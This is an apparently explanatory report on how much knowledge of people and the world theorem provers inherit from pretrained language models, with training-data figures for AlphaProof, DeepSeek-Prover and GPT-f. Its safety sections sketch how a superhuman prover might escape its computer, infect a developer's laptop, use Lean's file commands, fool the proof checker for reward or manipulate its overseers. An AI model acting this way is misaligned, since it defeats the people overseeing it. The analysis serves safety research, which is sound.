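# World Knowledge in Theorem Provers Trained on Data Made by Language Models

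## Why would anyone want a theorem prover that knows nothing about the world?

A theorem prover is an AI system that takes a mathematical statement in a formal language and searches for a proof that a computer can check. Mathematicians use provers to settle steps in an argument, and engineers use them to show that a program or chip meets its specification. Some people in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, would like a prover that is much stronger than any human mathematician but has no knowledge of anything outside mathematics, including people, computers and the physical world.

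Developers now build strong provers with language models, the systems behind chatbots, which have learnt from an enormous quantity of human writing. A language model may supply the prover's starting weights (the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts), translate human problems into the formal language, invent new theorems for the prover to practise on, or reason in English during the search for a proof. Any of these uses might give the prover knowledge of the world, which matters to a safety argument that assumes it has none.

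### How a computer checks a proof

A proof on a blackboard leaves gaps that a trained reader fills. A proof assistant allows none. It is, as Asterisk's *Automating Math* explains, a programming language for proofs, in a format much like code that a computer can read. Lean is the proof assistant that matters most for what follows, and this is a complete theorem in it:

```lean
theorem swap_sum (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := by
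  rw [Nat.add_comm a b]
```

The first line gives the theorem a name, `swap_sum`, and introduces two natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). After the colon comes the statement: adding them in either order gives the same result. The words `:= by` announce a proof, and the second line is that proof. It consists of one tactic, an instruction that changes what remains to be shown. What remains at the start is `a + b = b + a`. The tactic `rw`, short for "rewrite", looks up a fact called `Nat.add_comm` in Lean's library and uses it to replace `a + b` with `b + a`. That leaves `b + a = b + a`, and since the two sides are now identical, `rw` closes the proof. (This is a little like cheating, because the library fact is the very thing to be shown. Somebody proved `Nat.add_comm` earlier, by induction, from the definition of addition.)

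Lean expands the tactic into a proof with every step spelled out and passes it to the kernel, the small program that accepts or rejects a proof of a given statement. Bugs in even a long, complicated tactic do little harm, because the kernel checks whatever the tactic produces. The kernel does not check whether the statement means what its writer intended, and renaming the theorem `x17` would not change whether the kernel accepts it.

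Most of the mathematics written in Lean is in a shared library called Mathlib. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) put the number of machine-checked, human-proved theorems in Lean at over 100,000. They also stress that finding a proof can be notoriously hard, because the number of candidate strings of symbols grows exponentially with the length allowed, while checking one is easy. The verifier for Metamath, an older proof system, takes about 300 lines of Python code and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof.

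A prover learns to search that space from examples. A common kind is the state-tactic pair, which consists of an unfinished proof and the next step somebody took. The theorem above yields one pair, in which the state is "two natural numbers, with `a + b = b + a` still to show" and the tactic is the rewrite. After training on many such pairs, the model proposes tactics for theorems it has not seen. Lean runs each tactic and returns either a new state or an error, and the search continues until the proof is complete or the search reaches its limit. Other provers write the whole proof at once and then submit it to Lean.

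When the kernel accepts a proof, the developers can add it to the training data and train the model again, so that it attempts harder theorems in the next round. This is called expert iteration. If the system also produces the theorems it attempts, the process becomes a form of self-play, the method computers used to learn Go. In both cases the training signal is the kernel's verdict, "accepted" or "rejected", so no person has to grade the proofs. That verdict contains no information about the world, which is why people hope to train a prover that knows nothing about it.

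Some theorem provers without world knowledge are already in heavy use, though they handle only limited kinds of mathematics. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes a trade-off between tools that restrict the mathematics and run without help, and tools that allow nearly any mathematics but require much more from their users. SMT solvers, which answer queries in a simple logical language, are of the restricted kind, and Amazon's cloud business runs them a billion times a day as part of the security controls on its storage service. They contain no knowledge of the world for anyone to worry about. Lean is at the general end, where hand-written search routines get stuck and developers have turned to neural networks trained on human text.

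### Why check the proof if you could trust the prover?

The safety programme that would make most use of strong provers is guaranteed-safe AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines it by three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how an AI system's outputs affect its surroundings, and a *safety specification* describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* then supplies a guarantee that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The guarantee may be an outright proof, a proven bound on the probability of failure, or something weaker that improves with more computation, but it is never better than the world model. In a simple case from the paper, the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of *n* steps, so a system that provably meets the specification within the model will meet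 it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand and *n* is 100, that bound is about 90 per cent.

With this arrangement, nobody has to trust the AI that did the work. Testing can find failures but cannot show that none remain, and a system that recognised a test could behave well until the test ended. A proof has neither weakness. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that people can make even an inscrutable AI provide a proof with each action it recommends, that they can check the proof whatever the AI's goals, and that no AI, however intelligent, can prove a falsehood. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore leave open how developers build the AI at the core of the system and how they confine it.

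Guaranteed-safe AI does not require an ignorant prover, but ignorance adds protection because checking a proof covers only the proof. The prover also runs on a computer, and people read its output, act on it and sometimes write the wrong specification. Each of these gives an opening to a prover that understands computers and people. One that understands neither is less likely to be able to exploit a mistake outside the proof.

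Keeping a prover ignorant is in some tension with guaranteed-safe AI, where the theorem to prove is often about the world. If a prover has to show that a drone will never strike a bystander, the statement it receives includes a formal description of the drone, its motion and the bystander. Dalrymple and colleagues expect that many world models will have to cover human behaviour, and they suggest modelling it by nondeterminism. The model lists a set of things a person might do, and the verifier must confirm safety for every one. A prover could learn less about people from such a list than from a detailed psychological model, but it could still learn that people exist. An ignorant prover therefore fits best with pure mathematics and with software whose specification mentions only inputs and outputs, and less well with the physical systems that guaranteed-safe AI is partly meant for.

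### The argument for ignorance

Donald Hobson argued for such a system in 2024 on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. He assumes that many sub-problems of alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want, have solutions that are simple in the way expected utility theory is. Each solution would be a short, more or less unique mathematical structure that experts would recognise within a few days, even if they could not have invented it. If so, a machine that explores mathematics might find the solution without knowing what it was for.

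Hobson's machine would learn by self-play, and he proposes measuring which theorems it should look for by how often they get used. The machine would add a candidate theorem to its assumptions, try to prove or disprove random statements in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, and count how often it used the candidate. The associative law of addition should score well. Hobson notes that the false statement 1 = 2 would too, because everything follows from a contradiction, so the measure makes sense only for candidates that already have a proof. The machine would then look for simple structures that have many short and useful theorems, and people would add further requirements and change them when the results are disappointing.

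Hobson thinks it would be fairly safe to change the requirements repeatedly for a prover trained only on self-play, though this would be reckless with a system that could manipulate the people making the changes. In his view, a language model trained this way, even a very smart one, would pose a minimal risk of "human hacking", meaning output that manipulates its readers. (By "language model" he evidently means the architecture, with no human text in the training.) A system needs some idea of what people are like to manipulate them, and random statements of set theory do not provide one.

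A wider version of the idea is called STEM AI. Its developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and would use transparency tools (methods for finding out what a neural network is computing) to confirm that it reasons only about those problems. The main attraction is again that a system without models of human behaviour would be much worse at deceiving its overseers. More speculatively, modelling agents such as people may push a system towards becoming an agent itself, with aims and plans, so leaving people out might make that less likely.

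In October 2024, commenters on the discussion site LessWrong argued about how little a theorem prover could know about the world, beneath a post by TsviBT that gave an overview of methods for strongly amplifying human intelligence. The boldest claim was that a system that thinks only about mathematics need not know that a physical world exists, because nobody can deduce the world's existence from first principles. One commenter asked whether the system was supposed to derive it from the Peano axioms, the rules that define the natural numbers. Another granted that an enormously powerful reasoner might escape without any direct knowledge of its hardware or its operators, but thought this irrelevant because a proof assistant slightly better than the best humans would be enough, and it would be nowhere near that powerful.

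The argument is a good one about theorems. Mathematical truths hold whatever the physical world is like, so a reader cannot learn from a theorem alone which world they are in. But a prover's developers give it much more than theorems, and the argument does not cover the rest.

### Objections, and what remains of the argument

The strongest reply in the LessWrong exchange was that people do not know how to secure a computer against other people, let alone against a superhuman program already running on it. Such a program could escape without knowing much about human life. It would have to break out of its software, take over the machine and infect the laptop of a developer who logs in to find out what went wrong. Developers would log in because a training run costs millions, and they would want to check more than its scores on proof tasks.

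Lean is a general-purpose programming language as well as a proof assistant, and a Lean file can contain commands that read and write other files while Lean processes it. A prover that submits whole files therefore has some access to a computer unless its developers isolate the checker. In principle, it could discover this access by trial and error, as it discovers useful tactics. But finding a command that writes a file is far from planning to take over a data centre, and training that rewards only accepted proofs gives the prover no obvious reason to make such a plan. That training does give it a reason to attack the checker, since a prover that fooled the checker would receive the reward. The objection therefore shows that a prover that starts out ignorant may not stay ignorant, but not that it is as dangerous as one trained on security manuals from the internet.

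The objector on LessWrong also pointed out that if the prover is to be of any use, people will want to understand its proofs, which opens a much wider channel for influencing them than a yes or no answer. Formal proof narrows that channel because the kernel can check the proof and a person need read only the theorem, which a person usually wrote. This works well for a stated conjecture or a piece of software, but badly for Hobson's search, where the machine comes up with the structures and people have to make sense of them. Hobson also sees a danger unrelated to manipulation, which is that the search might turn up a short, efficient algorithm for a hostile AI. Such an algorithm would be no safer to run even if the prover that found it knew nothing about the world, so he advises giving the output to people who will not rush to implement the first code they see.

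Another objection is that a model that works only on engineering problems might design a second model without the same limits. This objection applies more strongly to STEM AI, whose subject matter includes engineering, than to a prover that is allowed only to return proofs of statements it receives.

A prover that knows nothing about the world may also be of limited use. The objector asked how anyone would get "world-saving work" out of a superhuman proof assistant. The defender did not believe it would enable such work, and claimed only that a system with superhuman mathematical ability and no knowledge of people or computers would be safer than a general AI that had both. STEM AI has a related problem. Its safety comes from not thinking about people, so it cannot help with alignment research that requires thinking about people, and it might speed up the development of powerful technology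 without making anyone better at controlling it. Hobson's assumption is an attempt to avoid this problem. If alignment has answers that someone can write down as pure mathematics, a prover without world knowledge can help find them. If it doesn't, the prover can still verify software and settle conjectures, though its advocates hope for much more.

A practical difficulty that bears more directly on how people build provers is that someone or something has to decide what to prove. In an exchange with Zoellner, in *All of Logan Zoellner's Comments + Replies*, Hobson argued that producing formal proofs suits self-play, but that doing anything beyond that requires the system to learn what mathematics looks like in practice, which takes a large amount of human-made material. Zoellner had asked whether an AI with a perfect record on the Putnam, an American competition for undergraduates, would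 also be superhuman at the Yang–Mills mass gap, a famous open problem in mathematical physics. Hobson was willing to imagine a system that was "magic" at set theory, but he thought it would be hard for a system to learn how to translate a loosely posed problem into a formula that captures it. He expected that a physicist would have to do much of that translation by hand.

Developers have mostly used language models to propose statements for the prover, which brings knowledge of the world back into the system. One design keeps the two apart by having a language model trained on the mathematical literature propose statements and a prover without knowledge of the world attempt them. One commenter, asked which half of such a system worried them more, said the language model by far, because it is trained to predict what people would write. A user who wanted a better paper on alignment than any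 in existence might ask the model for one dated 2045. The model would then have to predict who writes papers in 2045, perhaps an AI, and what goals that AI has. Hobson found the scenario far-fetched, since nothing in the training data would have rewarded such elaborate forecasts. Both nevertheless placed the knowledge of people in the language model, which chooses the problems. Dividing the work this way does not settle whether that knowledge stays there once the prover trains on those problems.

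### What counts as knowledge of the world

The defender on LessWrong thought that developers could keep a mathematical training set clean enough to avoid "tells", and that with more effort they could do the same for one that also included computer programs. They would have to dehumanise the programs by stripping out variable names and any other detail that hints at the physical universe. A variable called `patient_age` reveals that there are patients and that they age. Renaming it `v3` removes that clue but leaves others. For example, a program that divides by 86,400 and then by 365 contains the number of seconds in a day and days in a year, whatever its variables are called.

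Lixing Li has tried something close to this on a small scale, though to test finished models rather than to train one. Li took the Natural Number Game, a set of beginners' exercises in Lean, and renamed its identifiers so that a model would have to rely on the axioms and definitions it was given. Every model Li evaluated took longer on the renamed version, which suggests that the original names had helped by connecting the exercises to material from training. Renaming has limits, however, because a model trained on text about addition retains what it learned when an exercise calls addition something else.

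From here on, *world knowledge* means information about people, computers or the physical world that does not follow from mathematical axioms, such as the length of the year or the fact that people read proofs. *Human selection* means the effect of people's choices of axioms, definitions and problems on formal data, even when the data contains no facts about the world. The theorem `swap_sum` contains no world knowledge, but it does reflect human selection. Somebody chose to define the natural numbers and addition, and to record that the order of adding makes no difference, when there were infinitely many other true statements, nearly all of them dull. Mathlib is the result of a very large number of such choices.

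Human selection of mathematics is distinct from world knowledge. A network that starts from random weights and trains only on a library like Mathlib gets a lot of the first and very little of the second, while a language model trained on human writing with all the mathematics removed would be the reverse. The boundary of human selection is not always clear, since even the Peano axioms are a human choice. People who have tried to define an AI "without human mathematics" have had trouble deciding whether it may see theorems with their proofs removed, proofs generated by an older program, or a training curriculum that reflects somebody's sense of how mathematics develops.

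In principle, a sufficiently strong reasoner could learn something about humans from the theorems they chose to put in a library. The theorems are plainly not a random sample of the truths, so the reasoner could infer that something selected them, and the selection may be evidence about what that something is like. If a collection of competition problems contains unusually many about base-ten digits, for example, this might even suggest that whoever chose them has ten fingers. But only a reasoner that already has the idea of a body could use that clue. It is much less useful than a paragraph of English about how to get a tired system administrator to reset a password. If we treat the two as equally important for safety, we will either reject every possible prover or accept some that were trained on the whole internet.

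World knowledge has three routes into a prover:

- **Inherited weights.** A prover that begins as a language model keeps whatever its earlier training put into the weights and its later training fails to remove.
- **Visible content of the training data.** Statements, proofs, names and comments can contain facts about the world that a careful reader could find there.
- **Hidden signals in that data.** Data that a language model generated might pass on some of that model's traits through statistical patterns, even when the content looks unrelated to them.

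A prover trained from random weights can't inherit world knowledge from a pretrained model's weights, and filtering the training data reduces what it can learn from visible content. But if a language model writes that data, neither step clearly protects against hidden signals in it.

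## What does a prover inherit from an internet-pretrained base model?

Developers can start training a network from random weights or from weights copied from a network already trained on something else. A network with random weights outputs noise at first, and everything it learns has to come from the training that follows. The strongest open provers start from the weights of a base model, which is a language model that has been pretrained on a large body of text but has had no specialised training yet.

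Pretraining mostly consists of teaching a network to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a stretch of text, by adjusting its weights so that the correct token becomes more likely. The network can better predict what follows "The capital of Peru is" if its weights already encode "Lima", and what follows `(a + b) * (c + d` if it has learnt that brackets close. The same weights hold both, so a developer copying them into a prover has no separate set of weights for Peru to leave out.

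### Why provers do not start from random weights

The main reason to start a prover from an internet-pretrained model is that people have written very few formal proofs. Xin, Guo and colleagues, in *DeepSeek-Prover* (2024), write that relatively few mathematicians use formal proof languages, so the datasets are small compared with those for programming languages such as Python. Google DeepMind, in *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), also describes human-written formal data as very limited. Text in ordinary language and in programming languages, by contrast, is abundant.

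To produce the proof of `swap_sum`, whose only tactic was `rw [Nat.add_comm a b]`, a network with random weights would first have to learn that an opening bracket requires a closing one, that the `a` and `b` in the tactic should be the `a` and `b` in the goal, and that `add_comm` is the fact to use when two sides of an equation differ only in the order of a sum. A base model trained on program code has already seen many examples of the first two. It has probably seen the third as well, because `add_comm` abbreviates "addition is commutative", a phrase used in textbooks, forum posts and lecture notes. Li's experiment with renamed exercises suggests that such familiar names help.

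Pretraining also supplies common proof techniques, such as splitting into cases, arguing by contradiction or inserting a convenient quantity between two others. People describe these in English far more often than they write them in Lean. All of this is mathematics and the habits of people who write mathematics and code, which this report does not count as world knowledge.

### AlphaProof's training, stage by stage

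AlphaProof is Google DeepMind's theorem prover for Lean. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. Its learning method comes from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, shogi and Go through self-play. Google DeepMind says AlphaProof combines this method with a pretrained language model, so part of the prover was trained on a great deal of text before it attempted any theorems.

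*Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof and lists the size of each training stage in its supplementary tables. The network has 3 billion weights, with an encoder that reads the unfinished proof and a decoder that writes the next tactic. After pretraining, the developers fine-tuned the network on a small, specialised set of state-tactic pairs from Mathlib. During reinforcement learning, AlphaProof then searched for proofs and trained on what it found. The statements it attempted came from human problems that a separate language model had translated into Lean.

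| Stage | Data | Training steps | Examples per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 300 billion tokens | 3 million | 4,096 |
| Fine-tuning | 300,000 state-tactic pairs | 500 | 4,096 |
| Reinforcement learning | A store of 60 million state-tactic pairs, with 10% of training drawn from the fine-tuning pairs | 1 million | 4,096 |

In fine-tuning, the decoder could write at most 64 tokens for each of the 300,000 pairs, so the pairs contain at most 19.2 million target tokens (tokens the network learns to produce). The pretraining set has 300 billion tokens, more than 15,000 times as many, so human-written Lean proofs make up a tiny part of the network's training text.

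That comparison leaves out the unfinished proof that the network reads in each pair. If every unfinished proof filled the 1,024 tokens that the encoder accepted in pretraining, these inputs would add about 307 million tokens, still only about a thousandth of the pretraining set. Counting repeated passes does not close the gap either. Fine-tuning went through its pairs about seven times, based on the number of steps multiplied by the examples per step. The same calculation for pretraining gives roughly 12 billion examples with up to 256 output tokens each, or up to about 3 trillion in total, so the network must have gone through much of that text many times too.

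Reinforcement learning used much more data. A million steps of 4,096 examples come to about 4.1 billion examples. If the limit of 64 tokens per tactic still applied, that is up to 262 billion target tokens, or about a twelfth of the maximum for pretraining. A tenth of the examples came from Mathlib, so the network trained on each human-written pair well over a thousand times on average. By the end, AlphaProof had trained on an enormous amount of formal mathematics, nearly all of it its own work. Token counts cannot settle whether this later training removes what the network learned in pretraining, because a network does not lose what it learned in proportion to the number of tokens it later trains on.

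The supplementary tables of Hubert and colleagues give the quantity of pretraining text but not its sources. The term "language model" doesn't narrow the sources down much, because a developer can pretrain a language model on novels or only on code. If the text was mostly code and mathematics, AlphaProof began with less knowledge of people than a chatbot has. It would still have begun with some, since programmers write comments, sign their files and name variables after what they measure. The tables don't include a general-knowledge test score for the network right after pretraining, which would show how much it had picked up.

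### What a base model for mathematics knows about everything else

Tests of that kind exist for the starting weights of the first DeepSeek-Prover. Xin and colleagues began with DeepSeekMath-Base 7B, a 7-billion-weight base model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It is a useful case because a base model made for mathematics should have less world knowledge than most others a prover might start from.

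Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) gathered the mathematical text for *DeepSeekMath* from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Removing duplicates left 40 billion pages. They trained a small classifier to tell 500,000 known mathematical pages from 500,000 other pages, used it to rank the archive, and kept the highest-ranking pages, up to 40 billion tokens. This missed a good deal of mathematics that did not resemble the examples, so they looked for websites where the classifier had picked out more than a tenth of the pages, marked by hand the parts of those sites that held mathematics, and added the missed pages to the examples for the next round. By the fourth round, nearly 98% of the material was already in the collection, so they stopped. The final collection held 35.5 million pages, or 120 billion tokens, mostly in English and Chinese.

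The classifier accepts or rejects whole pages. If it accepts a forum thread about an integral, it also accepts a student's remarks in that thread about Friday's exam and the lecturer's handwriting. So a corpus of mathematical web pages will contain a fair amount about people, even though nobody selected the pages for that.

The model also learned from sources other than this corpus. Shao and colleagues started from an earlier DeepSeek model for program code, which they found a better starting point than a general language model. They then trained it on 500 billion tokens, of which 56% came from the mathematical web pages, 20% from code on GitHub, 10% from papers on a preprint server and 4% from a collection of mathematical code. The remaining 10%, or 50 billion tokens, was general English and Chinese web text from Common Crawl.

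DeepSeekMath-Base scored 54.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, including law, history and medicine. Guessing among the four options would score 25%, and Mistral 7B, a general-purpose model of the same size, scored 62.4%. DeepSeekMath-Base scored higher than Mistral 7B, 59.5% to 55.7%, on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult tasks that mostly require several steps of reasoning and depend less on knowing facts.

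DeepSeekMath-Base does not seem to owe its respectable MMLU score to mathematics and science alone. It scored 56.5% on those subjects, hardly better than its overall score, so it cannot have done very badly on the rest. Mistral scored lower on them, at 51.1%, but higher overall, as we should expect if DeepSeekMath-Base has more knowledge of mathematics than Mistral and less of other subjects.

Training on mathematics did not reduce the general score either. The code model scored 42.9% on MMLU when Shao and colleagues began training it on mathematics, and their final model scored 12 points higher. They credit the mathematical training with improving language understanding as well as reasoning. But they took the code model before the last phase of its own training, and the finished code model scored 49.1%. The gain over that version is about 6 points, and some of it may come from the general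 web text in the training mixture.

These scores are direct evidence of world knowledge in a prover's starting weights. The base model could answer more than half of a broad set of exam questions, most of them irrelevant to proving theorems, before Xin and colleagues trained it to write Lean. The resulting prover might do better or worse on the same test.

### The base models of current provers

Since then, developers of open provers have largely moved from mathematical base models to general-purpose ones. The largest version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2, from 2025, starts from DeepSeek-V3, a general language model. The Kimina provers and Goedel-Prover-V2, also from 2025, start from Qwen models, which Alibaba built for conversation, coding and questions on almost any subject. Nobody tried to restrict the training data of these base models to mathematics.

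Provers also inherit from other provers. The first Goedel-Prover was trained from DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, which was itself built on DeepSeekMath-Base. *Compile to Compress* (2026) further trained an 8-billion-weight Kimina model and the 32-billion-weight Goedel-Prover-V2 to produce two new provers, Kimina-Expert and Goedel-Expert. Goedel-Expert solved 110 of the 660 problems in PutnamBench, a Lean version of problems from the Putnam competition, which the paper reports as the best result among provers of similar size. Goedel-Expert is a specialised version of a prover that was already a specialised version of a general language model, so it has seen more than the formal mathematics in its last stage of training.

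Kripner and Straka (2026) complain in *NanoProof* that the open-weight provers stronger than their own come from large pretrained language models, and that the developers release neither the training data nor the training pipeline. Anyone can download an open-weight prover and put exam questions to it, but outsiders cannot read its training text to see what it might have learnt. For a safety case that depends on the prover's ignorance, access to the training text would be more useful than access to the network, because a test can reveal knowledge but can hardly prove that there is none.

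### How much did pretraining help GPT-f?

*Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving* (Polu and Sutskever, 2020) gives early evidence of what developers would lose by leaving out pretraining. The paper describes GPT-f, a prover that is small by today's standards, and compares versions of the same network trained without pretraining and with pretraining on different kinds of text.

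GPT-f worked in Metamath, where a proof step consists of a known theorem and the terms to substitute for its variables. For example, one way to start proving 3 + 2 = 5 is to use the theorem that two things are equal if both equal a third. Matching this theorem to the goal sets the first two terms to 3 + 2 and 5, but doesn't determine the third. The proof in the Metamath library uses 4 + 1. Polu and Sutskever turned to language models because they hoped a model could suggest such terms, which a mechanical procedure has trouble finding.

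Their library contained about 38,000 proofs, from which they extracted about 3 million proof steps. They set aside about 1,000 theorems for comparing models and gave every model the same search budget. Some models started with random weights. Others first trained on 260 billion tokens from Common Crawl, and some of these then trained on 16 billion more tokens of either GitHub code or a mixture called WebMath, which was one third GitHub code, one third mathematics papers and one third questions and answers from a mathematics website. The table gives the percentage of theorems each model proved.

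| Pretraining | 160 million weights | 700 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.96% | 31.58% |
| Common Crawl | 32.34% | 39.61% |
| Common Crawl, then GitHub | 33.61% | 41.55% |
| Common Crawl, then WebMath | 34.79% | 42.56% |

With the full course of pretraining, the larger network proved about a third more theorems, a gain of 11 percentage points. Its lead over the smaller network also grew. The larger network was only 2.6 points ahead without pretraining, and it did slightly worse than the smaller one with Common Crawl pretraining. After WebMath, it was ahead by almost 8 points.

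General web text accounts for about 8 of the 11 points, but the experiment's design does not show that broad knowledge helps with proofs. Common Crawl came first and supplied more than 16 times as many tokens as WebMath, and nobody tried WebMath without it. Some of the 8 points might therefore have come just as easily from mathematical text if the network had seen it first. Common Crawl also contains a good deal of mathematics and code, and plenty of ordinary prose in which brackets match and a name keeps its meaning from one line to the next.

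Polu and Sutskever suspected that pretraining helps because the network learns to detect patterns in text, called features, that are useful for formal reasoning. Most of these features could arguably be shallow and syntactic, but pretraining on GitHub alone helped less than pretraining on WebMath, which suggested to them that some were more elaborate. The difference is only about one percentage point, or ten theorems in a thousand, and chance alone can easily move a score by a point and a half in a sample of that size. WebMath did come out ahead for both networks, which is somewhat reassuring.

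The experiment is now mainly of historical interest. The largest network in the table has less than a quarter as many weights as AlphaProof, and the training data included hardly any of the machine-made proofs that later provers depend on. Training on more such proofs might make pretraining less valuable, because the network could also learn syntax and standard proof steps from them. Even in 2020, two rounds of training on the results of its own proof searches raised the larger pretrained network's score from 42.56% to 47.21%.

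### Does the prover need the facts?

Whether pretraining helps a prover is a separate question from whether facts about the world are what helps. GPT-f provides good evidence that pretraining helps, at least for small networks with little formal data. The popularity of base models among developers is weaker evidence, since free weights save a great deal of money and work whether or not they are the best starting point. It is hard to see how a fact such as the capital of Peru would help with a step in Metamath, and the experiments give little sign that such facts matter.

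Shao and colleagues trained a general language model with 1.3 billion weights on 150 billion tokens of mathematics, either immediately or after 400 billion more tokens of general text or code. They then compared the resulting models on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and MATH, a set of competition problems.

| Further training | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9% | 3.0% |
| General text only | 2.9% | 3.2% |
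| Mathematics only | 20.5% | 13.1% |
| General text, then mathematics | 19.1% | 14.4% |
| Code, then mathematics | 21.9% | 15.3% |

Training on the extra general text alone achieved almost nothing. When it came before the mathematics, it lowered one score slightly and raised the other slightly. Code did a little better on both tests. But every model here had already had general pretraining, so the comparison measures the value of adding more general text, not the value of having any. The tests were also ordinary mathematics problems with no Lean involved, though world knowledge ought to help on GSM8K, since its questions are about shopping, journeys and other everyday matters.

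For formal proof, Shao and colleagues also compared finished base models on miniF2F, a benchmark of formal competition problems. Each model received a problem in ordinary language and in the language of Isabelle, another proof assistant, along with an informal proof. The model had to sketch a formal proof, and an older automatic tool then filled in the gaps. DeepSeekMath-Base succeeded on 24.6% of the test problems and Mistral on 18.0%, so the model with more general knowledge, as measured by MMLU, was not the better prover. But the two models differ in many other ways, above all in how much mathematics they had seen, and the comparison does not show how DeepSeekMath-Base would have done with less knowledge of the world.

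Facts about the world could help a prover indirectly. A prover that reads problems in English may need to know that a week has seven days or that a deck has 52 cards. Once somebody has translated the problem into Lean, the statement contains the number and the prover no longer needs the fact. A network may also develop general skills, such as keeping track of which assumption belongs to which case, partly by reading stories and arguments about people. Those texts would then be useful in training even though the finished prover never needs their content.

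A prover that starts from Qwen or DeepSeek-V3 inherits facts about people whether or not they improve its proofs, because the same weights store those facts, the syntax and the mathematics. This matters to someone who worries about a current prover. If the facts don't help with proofs, though, a developer who wants a prover with little knowledge of people could hope to pretrain on text that contains very few such facts and lose almost no proving ability.

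An experiment to answer this question would pretrain three identical networks on equal amounts of text: ordinary web pages for the first, mathematics and code for the second, and mathematics and code stripped of comments and descriptive names for the third. All three would then get the same training on formal proofs. Of the experiments discussed here, GPT-f's is the closest to this, but each of its pretrained networks was trained on 260 billion tokens of web text before any of the specialised text.

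## Does later training on formal proofs remove that knowledge?

Training a base model on Lean proofs can leave a fact it learnt earlier, such as the capital of Peru, in one of three states. The fact may be *erased*, so that the weights no longer encode it. It may be *suppressed*, so that the weights still encode it but the model does not produce it when asked. Or it may stay *usable*, so that the prover answers "Lima" as readily as the base model did.

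If a prover answers a factual question correctly, it can still use that fact. A wrong answer is harder to interpret, because the fact may be erased or suppressed, or the prover may simply reply to everything with Lean code. To tell these apart, experimenters briefly retrain the model on material that does not contain the answers, then ask again. A suppressed fact will often come back, but an erased one should not, because the new material could not supply it. If the material does contain the answer, a correct reply may only show that the model relearnt the fact.

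The best comparison is with a model that never saw the facts. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) uses a model retrained without the content as its ideal. The same harmless fine-tuning should not bring back any of the content in that model.

| State of the knowledge | Score before brief retraining | Score after brief retraining on other material |
|---|---|---|
| Usable | Close to the base model's | Close to the base model's |
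| Suppressed | Low | Much closer to the base model's |
| Erased | Low | No better than a model that never saw the facts |

### Scores before and after formal training

Nobody appears to have published a general-knowledge score for a released prover both before and after its formal training. DeepSeekMath-Base, for example, has an MMLU score, but the prover that Xin and colleagues made from it does not. Several experiments come close to this comparison, and their results are mixed.

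The best evidence that knowledge can stay usable comes from *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2026), which compares a prover with 560 billion weights to Meituan's general reasoning model. The prover scored 79.2% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and the general model scored 80.5%, so a strong prover can also know a lot of science. But the two models were trained separately from the same base, so this is not a before-and-after comparison. The team also mixed conversation, coding and general knowledge into the prover's training to preserve its abilities outside Lean, so the result does not show what training on proofs alone would have done.

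*MathAdv* (Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 at successive stages of its training, though only on mathematics. The model answered multiple-choice questions in English about which theorem or idea would help with a problem, and direct-answer questions that required a result but no formal proof.

| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 | Multiple choice | Direct answer | Lean proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
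| Base version | 53.1% | 25.9% | 1.3% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 32.5% | 32.1% | 9.1% |
| After reinforcement learning | 33.9% | 37.0% | 11.3% |

Supervised fine-tuning lowered the model's multiple-choice score by more than a third, but its direct answers improved. If the training had simply erased mathematical knowledge, both scores should have fallen. The model may instead have become worse at handling a list of lettered options. The final version scored 38.7% on the multiple-choice questions when the experimenters added a search procedure that does not change the weights, so the score also depended on how they ran the model.

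The first Goedel-Prover did worse still, scoring 21.2% on multiple choice. Guessing would give about the same score if every question has five options, as the published example does. When Yuan and colleagues gave Goedel-Prover the correct multiple-choice answer as a hint while it was writing Lean proofs, it proved substantially fewer theorems, whereas general-purpose models proved more with the same hints. Goedel-Prover had become bad at using help in English, regardless of how much knowledge it retained.

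### One hundred examples restored a lost skill

In *Awakening the Sleeping Agent*, Chung, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried to restore function calling, an ability that Goedel-Prover-V2 had lost. In function calling, a model reads the description of a software tool, such as a weather service, and writes a correctly formatted request to it. Goedel-Prover-V2's developers had built the prover by fine-tuning the general model Qwen3-32B on 1.79 million examples of formal mathematics and then applying reinforcement learning in Lean.

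Qwen3-32B got 89.4% of the function calls right in the main part of the test. After supervised fine-tuning on formal mathematics, it got 4.6% right. Chung and colleagues then trained the resulting prover on 100 records of a model searching Lean's library and using what it found in a proof. The score rose to 83.8%, although none of the records involved anything outside Lean. The training repeated each record 128 times, for a total of 12,800 presentations, compared with 1.79 million earlier examples.

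More data did not help, with 1,000 records giving 83.5% and 18,000 giving 80.2%. Chung and colleagues take this as a sign that the skill was suppressed, since a model learning it from nothing should keep improving with more examples. They also stress that the test uses JSON, a common data format, while their records use XML-style calls. But the prompt in their appendix specifies a JSON object inside XML-style tags, so the prover had practised JSON. The argument needs a control, a comparable model that never learnt to call functions and then trains on the same 100 records. Without it, some of the recovery might be fast learning.

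The recovery was also incomplete. When none of the available tools suited the request, Qwen3-32B correctly refrained from calling one 80% of the time, but the retrained prover did so only 22% of the time. Function calling is also a skill, closer to a habit than to factual knowledge. Still, a model that had lost almost all of an ability by the usual measure regained most of it after a small amount of training on Lean. A prover's failure to answer questions about people would therefore be poor evidence that it knows nothing about them.

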